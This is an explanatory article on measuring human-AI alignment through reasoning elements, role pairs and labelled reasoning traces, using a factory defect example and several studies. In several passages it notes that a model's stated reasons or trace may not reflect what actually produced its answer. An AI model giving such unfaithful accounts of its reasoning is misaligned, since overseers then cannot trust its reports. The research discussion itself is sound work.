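# Measuring human-AI alignment at the level of reasoning steps and roles

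## Reasoning elements, roles and the case for measuring them

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human goals and values. Researchers mostly measure it by checking whether a system's answer or action is the one people wanted. A smaller line of work examines the reasoning that comes before the answer. Evaluators split a person's reasoning and an AI's into parts, such as goals and assumptions, and compare the corresponding parts. They also consider the role each is playing, because a person needs different things from a research assistant than from an advocate arguing a case. The list of parts comes from the teaching of critical thinking, and the list of roles comes from research on data analysis.

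Suppose that in one week a factory changes the supplier of a component and installs a more sensitive inspection camera, and its defect rate rises from 2% to 5%. An analyst and an AI both advise dropping the new supplier. The analyst has measured parts from the new deliveries and found that their dimensions fall outside the design limits. The AI relies on the fact that the rate rose when the supplier changed, and assumes that the new camera made no difference.

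That assumption could be badly wrong. If the old camera caught two in five defective parts and the new one catches them all, a factory with a steady true defect rate of 5% would have recorded 2% before the change and 5% after it. The AI's argument would then fail. The analyst would still have bad parts, but she would need measurements of the old supplier's parts to show that the new ones are worse.

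Nobody who saw only the advice could tell the two apart. Output-level alignment is complete here, meaning that the AI's final answer or action agrees with what people want, whatever reasoning led to it. The difference would show if the factory upgraded a second camera the next month and kept all its suppliers. The reported rate would rise again, and an AI that never considers cameras would blame whatever else happened that week. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) includes this among the field's known difficulties, noting that an AI can make a correct decision for incorrect reasons and that people find this hard to notice.

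Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, make a related distinction between weak and strong alignment. Weak alignment gives statistically satisfying answers in common situations. Strong alignment requires the ability to understand and reason about intentions and causes, which they argue an AI needs in order to recognise when a situation puts human values at risk. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, address the separate question of whether an AI ought to reason the way its users do. They argue that many people want it to, at least when the stakes are high.

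### Same answer, different reasons

The most direct measurement of the gap concerns moral judgement. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark to people and to seven large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots). Three human annotators from a pool of five judged each scenario. For three of the benchmark's five moral domains, people and models also picked their reasons from a fixed list, so the researchers could count reasons as well as verdicts.

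Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority of annotators' verdicts on 88% to 89% of items, but the models and annotators agreed less on the reasons. In one item, someone is told that they are supposed to pay cash at a toll booth and replies that they don't have to, because they stole the car. Every annotator and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models marked it as morally wrong, which is a judgment about the theft. Across all the items about duties and excuses, annotators chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9%), while the models chose "morally wrong" most often (57.0% for the three leading systems and 55.8% for four smaller open ones).

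Machidon and colleagues also report Jaccard overlap, which is the number of principles both sides chose divided by the number either side chose. If an annotator picks harm and disrespect and a model picks only harm, the overlap is one half. Overlap between people and models averaged 0.350 on everyday moral scenarios and 0.235 on duties and excuses. The annotators' overlap with each other was also low, at 0.420 and 0.265, so most of the disagreement between models and people on this measure also exists among people. The systematic shift from "irrelevant" to "morally wrong" is much better evidence that models differ from people, since ordinary human variation would not push every model in the same direction.

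The study's comparison of Claude and Gemini supports the practical case for measuring reasons as well as verdicts. The two models had almost identical verdict scores, 88.9% and 88.7%. For each reason on the list, Machidon and colleagues also compared the share of a model's choices that went to that reason with the annotators' share, then averaged the sizes of the differences. Gemini was substantially further from the annotators than Claude on this measure, a gap that a benchmark of verdicts alone would not show. However, the researchers used only five annotators, all of broadly Central European background, and deliberately selected scenarios with some moral substance, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other people or easier cases.

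*HEART* (2026) reports more agreement between human and LLM reasoning, but part of the difference between the studies comes from how they measure agreement. In its benchmark for emotional support conversations, human and LLM judges chose the better of two replies and explained why. The researchers coded both sets of explanations with a shared list of themes. When humans and LLMs preferred the same reply, their themes matched in 68% of cases. That figure counts a theme that neither side mentioned as a match, whereas Jaccard overlap ignores such themes, so the 68% cannot be compared directly with the 0.350.

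Both studies compare reasons that people and models stated. Machidon and colleagues warn that a stated reason does not prove what caused the verdict. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), a study of decision-making, similarly warns that agreement between human and LLM choices does not by itself show that the same mechanism produced them.

### The eight Elements of Thought

To say where two lines of reasoning differ, an evaluator needs names for the parts. A reasoning element is a part of reasoning defined by its role in the argument rather than its wording. The most relevant list here comes from Richard Paul and Linda Elder, who developed it for teaching. In *The Miniature Guide to Critical Thinking Concepts and Tools*, Elder (2020) lists eight Elements of Thought and holds that all thinking contains all eight. The factory case can illustrate each of them, with some invented detail.

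| Element | The analyst | The AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (the goal) | Fewer bad parts | A lower reported defect rate |
| Question at issue | Are the new supplier's parts faulty? | What changed in the week the rate rose? |
| Information (data, observations) | Measurements of delivered parts | Dates of the supplier change and of the rise |
| Concepts (definitions, theories) | A defect is a part out of tolerance | A defect is a part the camera flags |
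| Assumptions (what one takes for granted) | The measured parts are typical, and the old supplier's were better | The new camera changed nothing |
| Inferences (conclusions drawn) | The supplier's bad parts raised the rate | The supplier change raised the rate |
| Implications (what follows) | Without this supplier, fewer parts will fail measurement | Without this supplier, the reported rate will return to 2% |
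| Point of view | Someone who handles the parts | Someone who reads the production log |

The two sides come closest to agreeing in the inference row, which the recommendation is based on. They differ in almost every other row. The implications row gives the factory something to check. If the camera caused part of the rise, dropping the supplier will improve the parts but still leave the reported rate above 2%.

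Assumptions and inferences are the pair that people confuse most easily. *Distinguishing Between Inferences and Assumptions*, an article adapted from a book by Paul and Elder, gives the example of someone who hears a scratch at the door, infers that the cat wants to come in, and assumes that only the cat makes that noise. An inference is a conclusion drawn in the moment, while an assumption is usually a belief that the person already held and did not think to question. The article also describes two people who see a man lying in a gutter. One infers that he is a drunk, the other that he needs help, and the article traces their different inferences to different assumptions about who ends up in gutters. In the factory example, by contrast, the assumptions differ but the inferences are nearly the same, so a check on conclusions will miss the difference.

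The University of Louisville's *Paul-Elder Critical Thinking Framework*, a summary for students, separates the skill of identifying the parts of one's thinking from the skill of assessing how well one uses them. For the second skill, Paul and Elder supply another list, of standards such as clarity, accuracy and relevance. The dates in the AI's argument are accurate and relevant information, but they are insufficient, and Elder includes sufficiency among the standards. An evaluator who recorded only that both sides cited information would miss this. Paul and Elder made their list of elements for students, and even if it works in a classroom, two trained labellers may still disagree about which sentence contains the assumption.

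Elements also differ from steps. A reasoning trace is a record of how a person or a model reasoned about one problem. Researchers usually call a model's trace its chain of thought. A reasoning step is a continuous piece of the trace, marked off by a stated rule. For example, *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a study in which a text-matching program extracted the steps and LLMs scored each one for correctness.

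Suppose the factory's AI writes that the defect rate rose this week, that the supplier changed this week, that the new supplier's parts therefore caused the rise, and that the plant should drop the supplier. If each new statement counts as a step, this reasoning has four steps. The first two contain information, the third an inference and the fourth a recommendation. The most damaging assumption, which is about the camera, is never stated, so a scorer who marks the steps one by one can't mark it. A single step can also contain several elements or none. For example, "since the camera only takes pictures, the timing points to the supplier" contains an assumption, a piece of information and an inference, while "let me look at this again" contains no elements.

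### Who should adjust to whom

When the elements differ, either the AI or the person has to change. The factory could instruct its AI to check for changes in equipment before blaming a supplier. The analyst could also learn that this AI relies heavily on timing and treat its causal claims with more care.

Shen and colleagues reviewed more than 400 papers, published mainly between January 2019 and January 2024, and concluded that AI research often treats alignment as a fixed, one-way process of fitting machines to people. They propose "bidirectional human-AI alignment", which has two connected halves. "Aligning AI to humans" means using what people specify to train, steer and customise AI. "Aligning humans to AI" means studying how people's thinking and behaviour adapt to AI, and helping them to understand it, criticise it, work with it and adjust to it. Because the second half includes criticism,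 an analyst who learns when to overrule the AI fits the definition, even though the phrase can sound like a demand that people defer to AI.

Methods for measuring bidirectional alignment have lagged behind the concept. A later version of the review, *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), lists mutual understanding, long-term interaction design and the modelling of human values among the significant gaps in the literature. Shen, Knearem and nine other researchers then organised a workshop for CHI 2026, a human-computer interaction conference. Their proposal, *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), lists how to measure bidirectional alignment, both technically and socially, as an open research question.

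### Four roles and their counterparts

Whether a difference is damaging depends on what the person is using the AI for. An unlikely explanation from the AI is helpful while the analyst is still looking for ideas, but it does harm if the AI presents it as settled evidence an hour before the plant manager decides.

Wenskovitch, Fallon and colleagues, in *Beyond Visual Analytics*, sorted these situations in 2021 by the role of the human. Their subject was sensemaking, the work of turning a mass of data into an account that someone can act on, and they described four roles:

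- The Explorer does not yet know what to look for. The machine recommends data sets or labels that might be worth a look.
- The Investigator has a specific question, and the machine searches for and retrieves relevant material.
- The Teacher corrects the machine, by labelling examples or through feedback that the machine infers from the person's actions. The machine tries to learn how the person thinks about the subject.
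- The Judge decides whether the evidence supports a conclusion. The machine helps by pointing out possible bias, conflicting information or avenues that nobody has explored.

It is a vision paper and contains no experiment, but it describes effects on the human that an evaluator would miss by scoring only the AI's part of the work. Each role has drawbacks for the human as well as benefits. A Teacher who shows an image classifier the difference between vehicles and trees gains little expertise from it, and people in every role give up some control. Wenskovitch and colleagues cite research on automation in which people struggled to take over when the system failed, and struggled more as the level of automation rose.

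The other observation is that understanding can fail at different points in an exchange. Wenskovitch and colleagues separate four: what the human expresses, how the machine interprets it, how the machine responds, and how the human understands the response. In the factory, the analyst might ask why defects went up, meaning bad parts. The AI might interpret "defects" as camera flags and reply truthfully that flags rose when the supplier changed. The analyst would then believe that the AI had found a cause for the bad parts. Each message looks reasonable because the fault lies in the AI's interpretation, which nobody wrote down.

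Rationalize, a framework from the 2026 workshop on bidirectional alignment, joins these roles to the Elements of Thought. It pairs each human role with an AI role: Explorer-Guide, Investigator-Informant, Teacher-Student and Judge-Advocate. The teaching pair also runs in reverse, as Student-Tutor, with the AI prompting a person to clarify goals and question assumptions. The human and the AI work in what Rationalize calls a shared reasoning space, essentially an interface where each states elements such as purposes, evidence and assumptions so that the other can challenge them.

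Each pair puts its weight on different elements. The questions in the last column are one way of applying them to the factory.

| Role pair | What the AI contributes | Elements it stresses | A question for the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer-Guide | Suggests data, questions and angles | Purpose, point of view | Does the plant want fewer bad parts or a lower reported rate? |
| Investigator-Informant | Finds and ranks evidence | Information, inferences | Can dates alone show that the supplier is at fault? |
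| Teacher-Student or Student-Tutor | Learns from corrections, or prompts the person to reflect | Concepts, assumptions | Is a defect a bad part or a flagged part? |
| Judge-Advocate | Presents evidence, trade-offs and alternatives | Implications, assumptions, point of view | What if the supplier goes and the rate stays at 5%? |

The framework's own role-element matrix is fuller than this, with an entry for every pair under each of six headings: purpose, question at issue, information, assumptions, inferences and conclusions, and a final one that combines implications with point of view. Oddly, it has no column for concepts, although the accompanying text makes them central to teaching. According to the text, teaching breaks down when the AI relies on concepts that the human does not endorse, and one of its examples of useful feedback is telling a learner that a concept is too broad.

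The matrix has no concepts column, which matters to anyone who turns it into a scoring sheet. In the factory, the analyst and the AI mean different things by "defect", and much of their other disagreement follows from that. A rater would have to record the difference under assumptions or leave it out. The merged last column causes a similar but smaller problem, since two parties can foresee the same consequence and still disagree about whose interests count. Scoring all eight elements separately avoids both problems but makes the sheet longer.

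### What Rationalize proposes to measure

Most chatbots let a user approve or reject a whole answer. One proposal, element-referenced feedback, would let the user identify what is wrong with the reasoning, such as a false assumption, an unreliable source or a missing consequence. In the factory, this would matter even though the AI's recommendation may be right, because an analyst who simply approved it would also endorse the argument from timing. She could instead accept the conclusion and mark the assumption about the camera as unfounded. The framework's designers suggest that a log of such corrections could provide evidence of how alignment develops over time in each role.

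Rationalize, a workshop framework, also suggests four measures for comparing the human and the AI directly. For each role pair, an evaluator might track how similarly the two frame their purposes, how often they use the same sources, how often their inferences conflict, and how differently they assess consequences. The aim is to separate productive disagreement, which both sides can see and discuss, from alignment failure, which stays hidden. The paper gives no formulas for these measures, does not test them on data, and includes no user study.

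Applying the measures by hand to the factory example gives some idea of how they might behave. The two sides have similar purposes, but one aims for fewer bad parts and the other for a lower reported rate. They share no source except the defect rate, and an evaluator who checked would see at once that the AI had never used the measurements. Their expectations also differ, since only the AI's reasoning implies that the reported rate will fall back to 2%. The number of conflicting inferences is zero because both sides blame the supplier, so this measure would be as falsely reassuring as a comparison of outputs.

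None of the four measures covers assumptions, and the AI's worst mistake is an assumption. The designers may have meant the four only as examples, because their matrix has a column for assumptions and their account of feedback includes them. Still, an evaluator who adopted the four measures unchanged could learn that the analyst and the AI used different sources and expected different results without recording that the AI had ignored the camera.

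## Deciding what a good score should mean

Suppose an evaluator finds that the analyst and the factory's AI have only one source in common. That could be a bad sign, since the AI ignored the measurements of the parts. It could also be a good one, since two parties with separate evidence can catch each other's mistakes. Before scoring anything, the evaluator has to decide what good reasoning would look like. There are at least three standards to choose from:

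- Similarity: the AI reasons as this particular person does.
- Soundness: each part of the reasoning is correct by a stated norm, such as the rules of logic or a clinical guideline.
- Mutual understanding: each party can state the other's reasoning and find where the two differ.

An AI can meet a standard of soundness but fail one of similarity to human reasoning. For example, adding up weighted scores might be a sound way to rank patients for donor kidneys, but many people in an interview study that Keswani and colleagues cite used cut-off rules instead.

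The third standard is close to the description of a good "thought partner" in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024). A thought partner should understand us, be understandable to us, and know enough about the world to give both sides common ground. In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) propose a related goal, process alignment, which means that users can see and control how an AI does a task. The AI need not work as a person would, and they give the example of image generators, which start from random noise.

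### The case for an AI that reasons like its user

Keswani and colleagues argue for similarity combined with faithfulness, which means that the AI's account of its reasoning reflects what actually produced the decision. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When the stakes are high, people need to know why an AI decided as it did, so that they can predict where it will fail.
2. An explanation helps only if they understand it, and people find reasoning easier to understand when it resembles their own.
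3. The explanation must also be faithful, or they will base their predictions on a process that the AI does not use.
4. Some AIs act in a person's place. On ethical questions, that person may want the AI to act for what they regard as the right reasons.
5. Many people will therefore refuse to hand high-stakes decisions to an AI that lacks these properties, however well it performs.

They conclude that researchers should develop methods for building AI that reasons like its user, for the people who want it. They claim only that some people, organisations and governments may trust no other kind to act for them, not that such AI is always best.

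The second premise is the weakest. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested it directly, and much of their supporting evidence concerns trust. In one study they cite, dermatologists trusted a melanoma-diagnosis AI more when its explanations overlapped more with their own. But a doctor who trusts an AI because its reasoning resembles hers may trust it just as much when they are both wrong.

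The meaning of a good score also depends on which version of the person the AI should resemble. Keswani and colleagues want it to match the reasoning that someone would use with enough time and information. Their example is a hiring manager who says she values educational diversity but whose choices favour elite universities. In their view, the AI should follow the reasoning she endorses and show her where her choices conflict with it. This makes similarity harder to score, because a record of her past decisions would be the wrong reference.

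A similarity score needs a tolerance for each kind of difference, and for some kinds the tolerance is zero. Keswani and colleagues describe research on military medics, who would delegate triage to colleagues whose willingness to accept personal risk differed from their own, as long as it fell within an acceptable professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favoured patients from their own group.

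### What people said they wanted

To find out whether people want this kind of AI, Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 people in the United States, recruited through the research platform Prolific. They excluded eight who finished unusually quickly or slowly. Participants read about three AIs:

- Process-Hidden AI cannot accurately explain how it reached its output.
- Machine-Reasoning AI explains itself accurately, but its reasoning can feel foreign and is very different from the participant's own.
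- Human-Reasoning AI explains itself accurately and mirrors how "a thoughtful, informed person" would approach the problem.

Survey participants were told to assume that all three were equally accurate. When asked whether they could imagine any scenario in which they would prefer Human-Reasoning AI, 86.6% said yes. That question is easy to say yes to, and many of the scenarios they described were about wanting an explanation, which Machine-Reasoning AI also provides. The description of Human-Reasoning AI also refers to a thoughtful person in general, so the result is little evidence about whether people want an AI that reasons as they themselves do.

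Participants then chose an AI for each of 16 tasks. A statistically significant majority chose Human-Reasoning AI for five of them, including advice on moral dilemmas, bail decisions and military targeting. People leaned towards Machine-Reasoning AI for fixing software, analysing investment risk and flagging card fraud.

A later part of the survey tested similarity more directly. Participants imagined an autonomous car in an unavoidable accident and a hospital allocating kidneys, and ranked six AIs for each. All six would match the participant's own decisions equally well, so output-level alignment was constant. Participants usually ranked first an AI that was easy to understand, could be modified, and reasoned as they would want to. The same AI without the option to modify it came second, ahead of one that was just as easy to understand and could be modified but reasoned differently. Participants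 apparently valued similar reasoning more than the ability to modify the AI. However, the survey described the different reasoning as unlike "the one you would want to use", which comes close to telling participants which answer to give.

The survey also asked how much each of five qualities would increase trust, on a scale from 0 to 5, in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. The rating for similarity was 0.37 points higher when the stakes were high, the smallest increase of the five. The ratings for clear explanations and for correcting the user's own biases rose by 0.80 and 0.76. This suggests that people facing a serious decision want an AI that they can follow and that will correct them at least as much as they want one that thinks like them.

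### Objections and replies

Keswani and colleagues respond to the objection that people reason badly, so an AI that copies them will copy their errors. They say that their target is a person's considered reasoning, and that users should be able to mark habits they want the AI to avoid. This works for mistakes the user would recognise on reflection, but not for false beliefs the user would still hold after reflection. An AI that corrected those beliefs would be following a standard of soundness.

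Another objection is that a different method may be better. Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy is among the most important criteria and that people may not care how an AI forecasts the weather. They add that there is no principled reason why an AI that reasons like its user must be less accurate, and that early attempts did not always lose accuracy. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't justify marking down an AI whose unfamiliar method works better. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, take the opposing view that effective teamwork requires people and AI to align on results, not necessarily on the process. They still want people to be able to see and assess the AI's rationale.

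The objection with the most data behind it is that a team gains from partners who make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected human and AI answers to 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people, deciding by plurality vote, were right 62.5% of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of questions the group was right and the model was wrong, so always picking the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%.

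Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out when a person can safely use such a partner without knowing how good it is. In their basic model, a person and an AI estimate the same quantity. The person assumes that the covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth is at least δ, and that the covariance between the two parties' errors is at most γ. Let n be the share of the variance in the person's own estimates that is noise. Some fixed way of adding the AI's estimate is guaranteed to reduce the average squared error if and only if γ < δ × n. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, any useful signal from the AI is enough. The higher the covariance between the errors, the stronger the AI's signal or the noisier the person's estimates must be.

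In tests of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, the AI's errors correlated with human errors at 0.963 on a general forecasting benchmark and 0.216 on predictions of social science experiments. For the experiments, a prompt asking for contrarian reasoning changed the correlation to −0.338. The AI's own forecasts got worse, with mean squared error rising from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the combined human and AI forecast improved slightly, with its error falling from 0.00510 to 0.00490.

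Keswani and colleagues accept that an AI with a different approach can catch errors that people miss, but they also cite evidence that human-AI teams often fail to benefit. Shi and colleagues found the same difficulty when they tried 260 configurations of rules for choosing between the human and AI answers. On average, the best rule in each configuration scored 0.3 percentage points below the better of the human or the AI alone. A team benefits from the two making different mistakes only if it can tell which one is wrong in a given case.

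Both studies measured errors in answers, so neither is evidence about reasoning as such. Two people who reason the same way will make different mistakes if their data differ, and the same mistake can come from different reasoning. A low similarity score therefore doesn't show that an AI will be a useful partner. An evaluator who wants to know whether it will be should compare errors directly.

### Three cases

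The three standards give different verdicts on the following cases.

The first is a valid proof by a method that no human would use. The nearest real example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted it on November 20, 2026, after working with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step, and that two independent groups confirmed it is correct. It therefore clearly passes on soundness.

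The proof currently fails on mutual understanding. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* notes that Alpöge himself was not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. Similarity is harder to judge, and the proof may look more human once people can read it. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating's first impression was of "completely different ingredients". But Alpöge says in the announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he guided the approach and that the argument descends from one by Stepanov for a related problem.

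Soundness is a practical standard here because Lean can check proofs. Terry and colleagues recall that twelve referees could not certify an earlier machine-assisted proof, of the Kepler conjecture, after four years of work. Medicine has no equivalent tool for checking reasoning.

In the second case, the AI shares its user's mistaken assumption. Suppose the factory's analyst had never measured any parts and, like the AI, assumed the new camera made no difference. Their reasoning would be almost identical, and each could describe the other's perfectly. Only a check on soundness would reveal the problem, and it would need information that neither of them had used, such as how many bad parts the old camera missed.

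Working with an AI may make this case more common. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, unassisted people in the study by Shi and colleagues were right 36.7% of the time. People who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, were right 20.6% of the time. The comparison was observational, so the assistance may not explain the whole difference. But if people adopt an AI's mistakes, their reasoning will get worse as it becomes more similar to the AI's.

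The third case is an open dispute about which risks are acceptable. Suppose the analyst and the AI agree that the supplier's parts are worse and that replacing the supplier will delay orders by a month. The analyst would accept the delay to keep bad parts from customers, while the AI would accept a few bad parts to keep the orders on time. A soundness check can cover the facts and the inferences, but it can't determine which risk to take unless the factory has already adopted a rule for that. Under similarity, the AI scores lower for the difference unless it falls within a range the analyst tolerates. Under mutual understanding, the pair can still score well while disagreeing.

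| Case | Similarity | Soundness | Mutual understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proof that nobody can yet follow | Low, as far as anyone can tell | Pass | Fail, for now |
| AI and user share a false assumption | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Dispute about acceptable risk | Fail, unless the user tolerates the difference | Pass on the facts, no verdict on the risk | Pass, if each can state the other's position |

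### Productive disagreement and hidden breakdown

The dispute about risk is an example of productive disagreement, which *Rationalize* (Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from hidden alignment failure. The difference is whether the parties can find the disagreement, regardless of its size.

In the factory example, "defect" can mean a bad part or a camera flag. If the AI states its definition, the analyst can object, and they can agree to report both numbers. Otherwise, they will keep using the same word for different things. An evaluator who counted open conflicts would find one in the first conversation and none in the second, and would score the second higher even though the collaboration was worse.

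A better test is to ask each party separately what the other is trying to achieve and what it is assuming, then compare the answers with what the other party says about itself. Errors in these descriptions point to a hidden breakdown. If the descriptions are accurate but the positions differ, the parties can at least discuss their disagreement, although they may not resolve it. The test misses false assumptions that both parties share, because they don't disagree about them. It also relies on the AI describing its own aims and assumptions faithfully.

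### Choosing a standard by purpose

The choice depends on what the person will do with the AI's reasoning:

- If the AI will act in the person's place without review of each decision, score similarity to the reasoning that the person endorses, especially on goals and acceptable risks.
- If the person only needs a correct result, and a reliable way of checking the reasoning exists, score soundness. An unfamiliar method should cost the AI nothing.
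- If the person will make the decision with the AI's help, score mutual understanding, and treat a visible disagreement as acceptable.

For a delegate or a partner, the evaluator should also check whether factual assumptions and inferences are sound, because an error that both sides share will pass the other two standards. This second score should stay separate, since good communication could raise an average enough to hide a serious mistake. The factory's analyst makes the decision herself, so her evaluator would check whether she and the AI can each explain the other's case, and would separately check how the new camera affected the defect rate.

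## Recording reasoning and labelling its parts

For both of those checks, an evaluator has to record the reasoning of the analyst and the AI, divide it into units that can be compared, and label the units. Researchers have done all of this at scale for AI reasoning about mathematics, but much less with the eight Elements of Thought.

### Getting reasoning from a person

In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking while they solve a problem, and researchers transcribe the recordings. The method captures reasoning in the order it happens, including dead ends that people would leave out of a written report. It tends to miss routine steps because people leave well-practised steps unsaid, as Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. For example, an analyst who has measured thousands of parts might check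 her gauge without mentioning it.

One participant took 166 tokens (words or word fragments) to explain why dominoes cannot cover a chessboard that has lost two opposite corners. Every domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour. The participant voiced no check of this argument, and the transcript alone doesn't show whether they checked it silently or not at all. The model DeepSeek-R1 used 7,632 tokens on the same problem and went over the colours of the squares repeatedly.

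A form with a box for each element gets people to record things they seldom say aloud. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest interfaces that prompt someone exploring data to state a purpose, questions and constraints. But a prompt can also change the reasoning. A box marked "assumptions" might lead the factory's analyst to think about the old supplier's parts for the first time, and the evaluator would then credit her with examining something she had overlooked.

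Interaction logs record what people do, such as which files they open and which searches they run. Logging requires no effort from people and gives them no chance to tidy up their reasoning afterwards. But logs don't record the reasons for actions. The analyst's log would show that she opened the measurements before she blamed the supplier, but not what she concluded from them. Logs are probably most useful for checking think-aloud reports. Kargupta and colleagues note that cognitive scientists have tested such reports by comparing them with an independent record of the process.

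### Getting reasoning from an AI

A model's trace is the fullest source of data on its reasoning, and researchers can save all of it if the model is open. Companies often release only a summary of the trace, which is why Kargupta and colleagues left out commercial models such as Gemini and GPT-4. Even a full trace may not reflect what produced the answer, so researchers need separate tests to check whether it does.

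A model's final response is a poor substitute for its reasoning trace. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) labelled the output of 15 models on 100 mathematics problems. Seven open reasoning models spent 9% to 14% of their tokens exploring possible approaches. For three commercial reasoning models, the researchers could see only the final response, and exploration took up less than 1% of it. Those models may well have explored in their hidden reasoning. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) also found that models' final responses compress the thinking in their internal traces.

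Evaluators can also request a structured answer. For an AI that supplies evidence, Dasgupta and colleagues propose a format that always shows the information used, the inferences made and the implications. This makes the AI's reasoning easy to compare with a form that a person has filled in. It also guarantees an entry under every heading, even for items that did not come up while the model was working out its answer. Evaluators can ask any model to explain its answer afterwards, but this explanation is the least direct evidence because the model writes it after producing the answer.

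The evaluator should use the same source for both parties. If the analyst talks and the AI fills in a form with headings, the AI will seem to state more of its assumptions even if the two reasoned identically. A reasonable compromise is to collect a natural record from each party first, then have both fill in the same form, so that the form can't influence the record.

### Cutting the record into units

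Suppose the factory's AI does mention the camera this time, and writes two lines:

*The defect rate rose this week, and the supplier changed this week. The camera changed too.*

*Since the camera only takes pictures, the timing points to the supplier. The plant should drop the supplier.*

The number of units depends on the rule for cutting:

| Rule | Units | Units marked as an assumption |
|---|---|---|
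| Line break | 2 | 1 (50%) |
| Sentence | 4 | 1 (25%) |
| Claim | 6 | 1 (17%) |
| Overlapping span | 5 | 1 (20%) |

The claims are that the rate rose, that the supplier changed, that the camera changed, that cameras only take pictures, that the timing points to the supplier, and that the plant should drop it. The overlapping spans are the first two sentences (information), the clause about what cameras do (an assumption), the whole sentence containing that clause (an inference), and the recommendation (another inference). The AI makes the same single assumption however its reasoning is divided, but the share of steps labelled as assumptions varies threefold. Readers therefore can't interpret a statement such as "a quarter of the AI's steps are assumptions" without knowing the rule used to divide the reasoning into steps.

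The difference is much larger in real traces. Li and colleagues cut 1,500 responses into sentences and got 410,991 units, about 274 per response. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues had a language model cut the traces wherever it judged that a new cognitive step began. The 100 samples that people later checked contained 1,633 steps, about 16 per sample. The problems and models differed, so the cutting rule explains only part of the gap.

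Splitting reasoning traces into sentences gives every trace the same kind of unit, which makes large comparisons easier, but a single thought can run over several sentences and be counted several times. Letting a model choose the boundaries keeps thoughts whole, but another model might choose different ones. Splitting at line breaks is the simplest method, but the resulting units mostly reflect formatting habits.

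Dividing reasoning into steps is harder when comparing a person with an AI, because speech has no line breaks and automatic transcripts may have little punctuation. One transcript that Kargupta and colleagues print runs through several thoughts without a full stop. A sentence rule would count it as one long step and the equivalent AI text as many. Claims and spans work better here because they depend on content. Kargupta and colleagues chose spans, marked by the positions of their first and last characters, so that one passage could carry several labels.

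No cutting rule can capture an unstated assumption, like the one about the camera in the AI's original argument. To include such assumptions, an evaluator needs a separate list of what the argument requires. Labellers will probably disagree more about that list than about the text.

### Four sets of labels

Three label sets besides the Elements of Thought have a following or are backed by a large study. The last column of this table shows one plausible way to label the sentence "Since the camera only takes pictures, the timing points to the supplier."

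| Label set | Number of labels | What a label describes | The camera sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements of Thought | 8 | Role in the argument | Assumption, inference |
| Schoenfeld's episodes | 7, plus "Answer" | Stage of solving a problem | Analyse |
| Bloom's taxonomy | 6 | Kind of thinking | Understanding or analysing |
| Kargupta and colleagues' elements | 28 | Mental operations, structures and controls | Causal organisation, forward chaining |

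Alan Schoenfeld developed his episodes from hundreds of hours of video of people thinking aloud about mathematics. The episodes are reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring, verifying and monitoring. Li and colleagues added an eighth label for the point where a model gives its final answer. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals, runs from remembering through understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating to creating.

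Kargupta and colleagues drew their 28 elements from cognitive science and sorted them into four groups:

- Four invariants, or properties that reasoning should keep throughout, such as logical coherence.
- Five meta-cognitive controls, by which reasoners monitor and direct their own thinking. Self-awareness and goal management are examples.
- Seven ways of organising knowledge, for example by cause, time or rank.
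- Twelve operations, such as verification, backtracking and forward chaining (working from known facts towards a goal).

Bloom's and Schoenfeld's categories divide the same text differently. In an example from Zoumpoulidi and colleagues, recalling a theorem counts as remembering in Bloom's categories and analysing in Schoenfeld's. Repeating a question word for word and paraphrasing it both count as reading in Schoenfeld's categories, but in Bloom's the first is remembering and the second is understanding.

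The choice can change a study's conclusions. Both teams examined DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Li and colleagues found that implementing took up almost the same share of tokens in both models, 36.4% and 36.5%, and concluded that this kind of training preserves the structure of reasoning. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues found that applying made up 32.9% of DeepSeek-R1's steps and 43.9% of the smaller model's, and reported a shift in thinking style. The teams used different problems, units and labels, so it is unclear which difference produced the disagreement.

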